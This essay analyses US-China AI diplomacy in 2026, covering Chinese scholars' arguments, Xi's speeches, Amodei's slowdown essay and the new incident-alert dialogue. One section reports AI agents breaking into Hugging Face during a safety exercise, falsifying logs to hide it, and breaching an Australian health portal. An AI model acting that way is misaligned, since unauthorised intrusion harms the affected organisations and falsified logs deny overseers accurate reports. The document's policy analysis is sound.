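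Officials from the two governments had met to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that meeting to "setting up the table" because it produced no concrete results. The next meeting took place more than two years later.

Chinese authors mostly welcomed the new dialogue. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, published in a state magazine, Xiao Junyong (2026) warned that time for cooperation was running out as AI moved into weapons and nuclear decision-making. A speaker quoted in China Daily pointed out that Washington and Moscow had worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and said that cooperation "is not a concession". A centre at Fudan University was more cautious and expected the rivalry over chips and models to continue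 alongside the talks.

State media were much less friendly to American companies. On June 25, People's Daily Online (2026) complained that some American institutions, technology companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite what the presidents had agreed. By blaming companies and unnamed politicians, state media could attack the Trump government's own policies, such as the chip controls, without insulting Trump, whom Xi was about to visit.

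### Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao

The two fullest Chinese arguments for cooperation are in the Tsinghua collection of June 2026, which also contains Lu Chuanying's comparison of the two countries and Qi Haotian's essay on deterrence. Xiao Qian wrote her argument for cooperation before Trump's visit, so she was not just defending a decision the leadership had already made.

Xiao worries that governments will mistake AI accidents for attacks. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government harmed by one may not be able to tell whether it malfunctioned or an enemy used it deliberately. She wants the two countries to tell each other about major AI incidents, discuss how to test models, and take steps to build confidence about military AI. Her argument holds even without goodwill, because governments that distrust each other are the most likely to misread an accident.

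She objects to American talk of winning the AI race because safety cooperation becomes politically difficult once each side treats the other's progress as its own loss. The criticism is fair, but she applies it only to Washington. China's Five-Year Plan refers to seizing commanding heights in AI, and she doesn't ask how that sounds to Americans.

Sun Chenghao starts from the principle Xi and Biden accepted in November 2024, that nuclear weapons must stay under human control. He would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too, and then the United Nations. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons and leave Track 2 dialogues to work out which ones. But he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI might even be useful there. His version of human control therefore requires a person to make the decision but allows AI in the systems around that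 person.

Sun suggests that, on less sensitive subjects, the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The first technical risk he lists in the essay, which Xiao and colleagues published, is loss of control over advanced AI. American authors such as Aschenbrenner share this worry but want to negotiate with Beijing only from a commanding lead, while Sun would start now with the easier topics.

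Neither scholar mentions an American race strategy, and Sun names no Western work on AI. Xiao's choice of the *International AI Safety Report* is understandable, because it describes dangers to everyone and includes no demand that China accept second place. The two essays are good evidence that some Chinese strategists want coordination, but they give little indication of what those strategists think of *Situational Awareness* or MAIM.

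### Xi on loss of control

In July, Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. Foreigners had previously seen only summaries of his most detailed remarks on AI, so a public speech was unusually good evidence of what he wanted people to hear.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati notes that Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控). He had used the idea in January about future technologies in general, but this was the first time he is known to have applied it to AI. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which suggests he may think some dangers come from flaws in the models themselves.

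Arcesati doubts that this puts him close to Western writers who fear superintelligence. Chinese officials have talked for years about keeping AI "controllable" (可控), by which they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control included preserving people's own judgement and power. Someone can worry about people depending too much on machines without expecting them to be taken over by machines.

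Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a larger change. She says in the same forum that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, if at all. She thinks they could treat the dangers of the strongest models as remote while China's models lagged, but that this became harder as Chinese companies approached the frontier. She adds that Beijing also wants to look responsible to the countries where it hopes to sell AI. If she is right, Xi's speech included safety more because of China's own progress than because of any American essay.

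In the speech, Xi also renewed China's commitment to open models, but he didn't resolve the problem that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Beijing to respond with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. She also thinks China founded the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization to compete with the United States over global rules. Xi was therefore speaking at least as much to developing countries as to Washington.

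### The summer's incidents

That summer, AI agents caused the kind of trouble Xiao Qian had described. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

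Xi was almost certainly not responding to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on July 20, the day the Shanghai conference ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Among Chinese strategists, Xiao Qian gave the clearest known response. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that it was "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without official talks, given the growing number of incidents with advanced systems. The article is dated September 3, nine days before Amodei called for a slowdown.

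The falsified logs support her earlier argument. If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital and altered its records, Chinese investigators would have to decide whether the American government had ordered the attack, using evidence that could be false. A call from Washington might help if the investigators believed it.

The head of China's Ministry of State Security also wrote about AI in September. The Associated Press quotes his call for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". He could mean runaway agents, but his ministry works on espionage and political threats. "Security" here probably translates 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so we can't tell from the English which risks he meant.

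### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slowed down, and that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

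*Global Times* responded the next day with its "Cold War playbook" editorial, and Guo Jiakun gave his warning about fearmongering the day after that. The editorial said the essay looked like an argument about global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The same report dates the Chinese security official's article about "certain nations" to the day Amodei's essay appeared, so the article is even less likely to have been a reply.

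These replies treat the call to slow down as a way to hold China back. The quoted passages don't discuss whether AI is developing too fast or whether Amodei is right about the agents. *China Daily* came closest to treating the essay as an offer, because its article also argued for cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone.

The complaint about containment is partly fair. The first two of Amodei's three steps would slow down companies in the United States and other democracies. On their own, those steps would help China by giving its companies time to catch up. The chip restrictions are meant to prevent that, which makes the slowdown safer for Washington but also gives Beijing a good reason to refuse it.

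Even an equal slowdown would hurt the country that was behind. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones and both countries halve their speed. China would then need 12 months to reach today's American level. Chinese officials could believe that AI is dangerous and still reject a plan that kept China in second place for longer.

Amodei's essay also came at a bad time, only days after the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. A reader in Beijing might well have seen the accusation and the essay as parts of one campaign, though there is no evidence that they were.

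None of the quoted official replies dismisses the September essay as marketing, although critics could have argued that a company that calls its products dangerously powerful is also advertising their power. The closest argument came in June, when Liang and Hu wrote that Anthropic attacked Chinese AI out of anxiety, which treats the company as a worried competitor. No Chinese AI company or international relations scholar is known to have answered the essay in public, so people outside the government may have read it differently.

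Trump didn't want a slowdown either. He said "whoever wins AI, wins", and he and Xi both rejected the calls from American technology companies, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). No government proposed Amodei's plan to Beijing, so China has never had to say whether it would accept a slowdown on better terms.

### One dialogue, two names

On July 21, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials planned to hold AI talks before Xi's visit to the United States, which was due to start in late September. Four days after Amodei's essay, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was willing to use those talks to discuss dangers facing both countries.

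The talks took place in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. On the first day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not answer at once. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

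About a week after it rejected Amodei's essay, Beijing was discussing AI risks with the US Treasury. Bessent's proposal came from a government and would not have slowed Chinese AI development. The chip controls stayed in force, but he didn't ask China to accept them as part of a safety plan. It is unclear which of these differences from Amodei's essay mattered most to Beijing.

The two governments then published the results of Xi's visit in almost the same words. The White House issued its version first, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's English text followed on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

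| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

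The sentences match so closely that the two teams probably worked from one draft and each used its own term for the technology. Their only practical difference is a small one over the date.

"Super intelligence" is also a broader term here than in the American essays. Trump wants his government to use it for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Superintelligence in the essays' sense does not exist yet, so a channel limited to it would have had nothing to report.

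The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing never confirmed this. When journalists asked, the Foreign Ministry said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* takes this to mean that Beijing attaches importance to the term itself, which slightly overstates what the ministry said. The ministry's statement calls the issue "the artificial intelligence phrasing question" and never uses Trump's term.

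Beijing had a practical reason to avoid the term, because its literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, already means superintelligence in the stronger sense. If that word appeared in an official agreement, Chinese officials and companies might conclude that the leadership expected superintelligence soon. The ministry gave no reason for avoiding it, and may simply have disliked being told what to call AI.

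Beijing praised the dialogue. Xinhua marked its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), as urgent, and on September 28 Guo called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo also wanted the United Nations to have a central role, which neither government included in the passages on AI it published.

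Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, lead the dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, describes it as part of the trade consultations and counts the September exchange as its first session. The negotiators already knew each other and had a summit to prepare, which helps explain why the two sides agreed so quickly. But neither man works mainly on AI or nuclear weapons, so they will need specialists if the talks become technical.

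### What would count as an incident

The agreement doesn't define what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to send a warning. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

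The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Even under Triolo's, Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about an attack by American agents on an American site. The Australian breach would meet neither threshold because it happened in a third country. The year's two best-known incidents might therefore have produced only one warning, or none.

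Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings. Without such rules, a government could learn about an incident from the news at the same time as its rival.

Deliberate attacks are harder still. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes them from accidents during AI research, but as Xiao Qian pointed out, it may take time to discover which has happened. Officials would have to send an early warning before anyone knew the cause, and those who fear that the other side will use the information or blame them for the damage will be tempted to wait.

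### Shenzhen

Bessent described the agenda in more detail on November 10. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The incident channel was still being set up. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before he left for China, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

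On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The restriction affects companies that can't buy such chips at home and instead use them over the internet in another country. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The summit still took place three days later.

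Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His statement is much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons that Sun wants to extend, but also vaguer, since it doesn't say which systems people should control or how.

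In the readout, Beijing still used "artificial intelligence" rather than Trump's term. It also used the phrase "relationship of strategic stability" to describe the whole US-China relationship, including trade and Taiwan. Although the phrase sounds like nuclear theory, it is not a Chinese reply to American writing about AI and deterrence.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. This claim should count as unconfirmed. The Chinese readout does not mention such an agreement, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI.

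Both governments had promised an exchange on AI in November, but there is no public report of a separate session that month. The new Board of Trade did hold its first meeting, by video on November 13, and the Commerce Ministry announced it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The officials responsible for the AI exchange may have met without announcing it, missed the date, or counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. The last would fit what Bessent said before the trip.

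Neither government is known to have published a threshold for warnings or named the office that would send them. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Why the governments started talking

The presidents agreed to the dialogue before the summer's incidents and four months before Amodei's September essay, so neither can have caused it. The essay could still have affected the agenda, but the talks didn't take up its main proposal.

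The incidents are a better explanation for the warning channel. They probably made it easier for Bessent to propose and for Beijing to accept, because officials could now point to real cases, although Xiao Qian had asked for such a channel before any of them happened. This is an inference from the timing, since no Chinese ministry is known to have mentioned the incidents when it explained the agreement.

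More capable models may have helped start the dialogue. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out a month before the Beijing summit, and Geopolitechs asked in a headline whether the model was restarting the talks. But Sun notes that the two sides had promised to cooperate on AI after their leaders met in Busan in 2025, before Mythos existed.

Summit politics explains more of the details. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months and needed agreements to announce. An incident channel requires little of either side, slows neither down and lets both governments appear responsible. This would also explain why trade officials run the dialogue and why the agreement contains so little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

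Some Western writing may have helped less visibly. In November, Bessent wanted to discuss model testing and human control, and he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. Xiao Qian's essay covers nearly all of these topics, and she writes that Chinese and American experts had already discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks in Track 2 dialogues. The Tsinghua center and Brookings alone had held 14 rounds since 2019. Participants could take ideas to their ministries, and the *International AI Safety Report* gave them a text that neither side had to reject.

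The American strategies could also have reached Beijing through Washington, by changing what American officials worried about before they met their Chinese counterparts. JD Vance had read "AI 2027". But no public record connects that scenario, or any other American strategy, to the proposal Bessent made in September.
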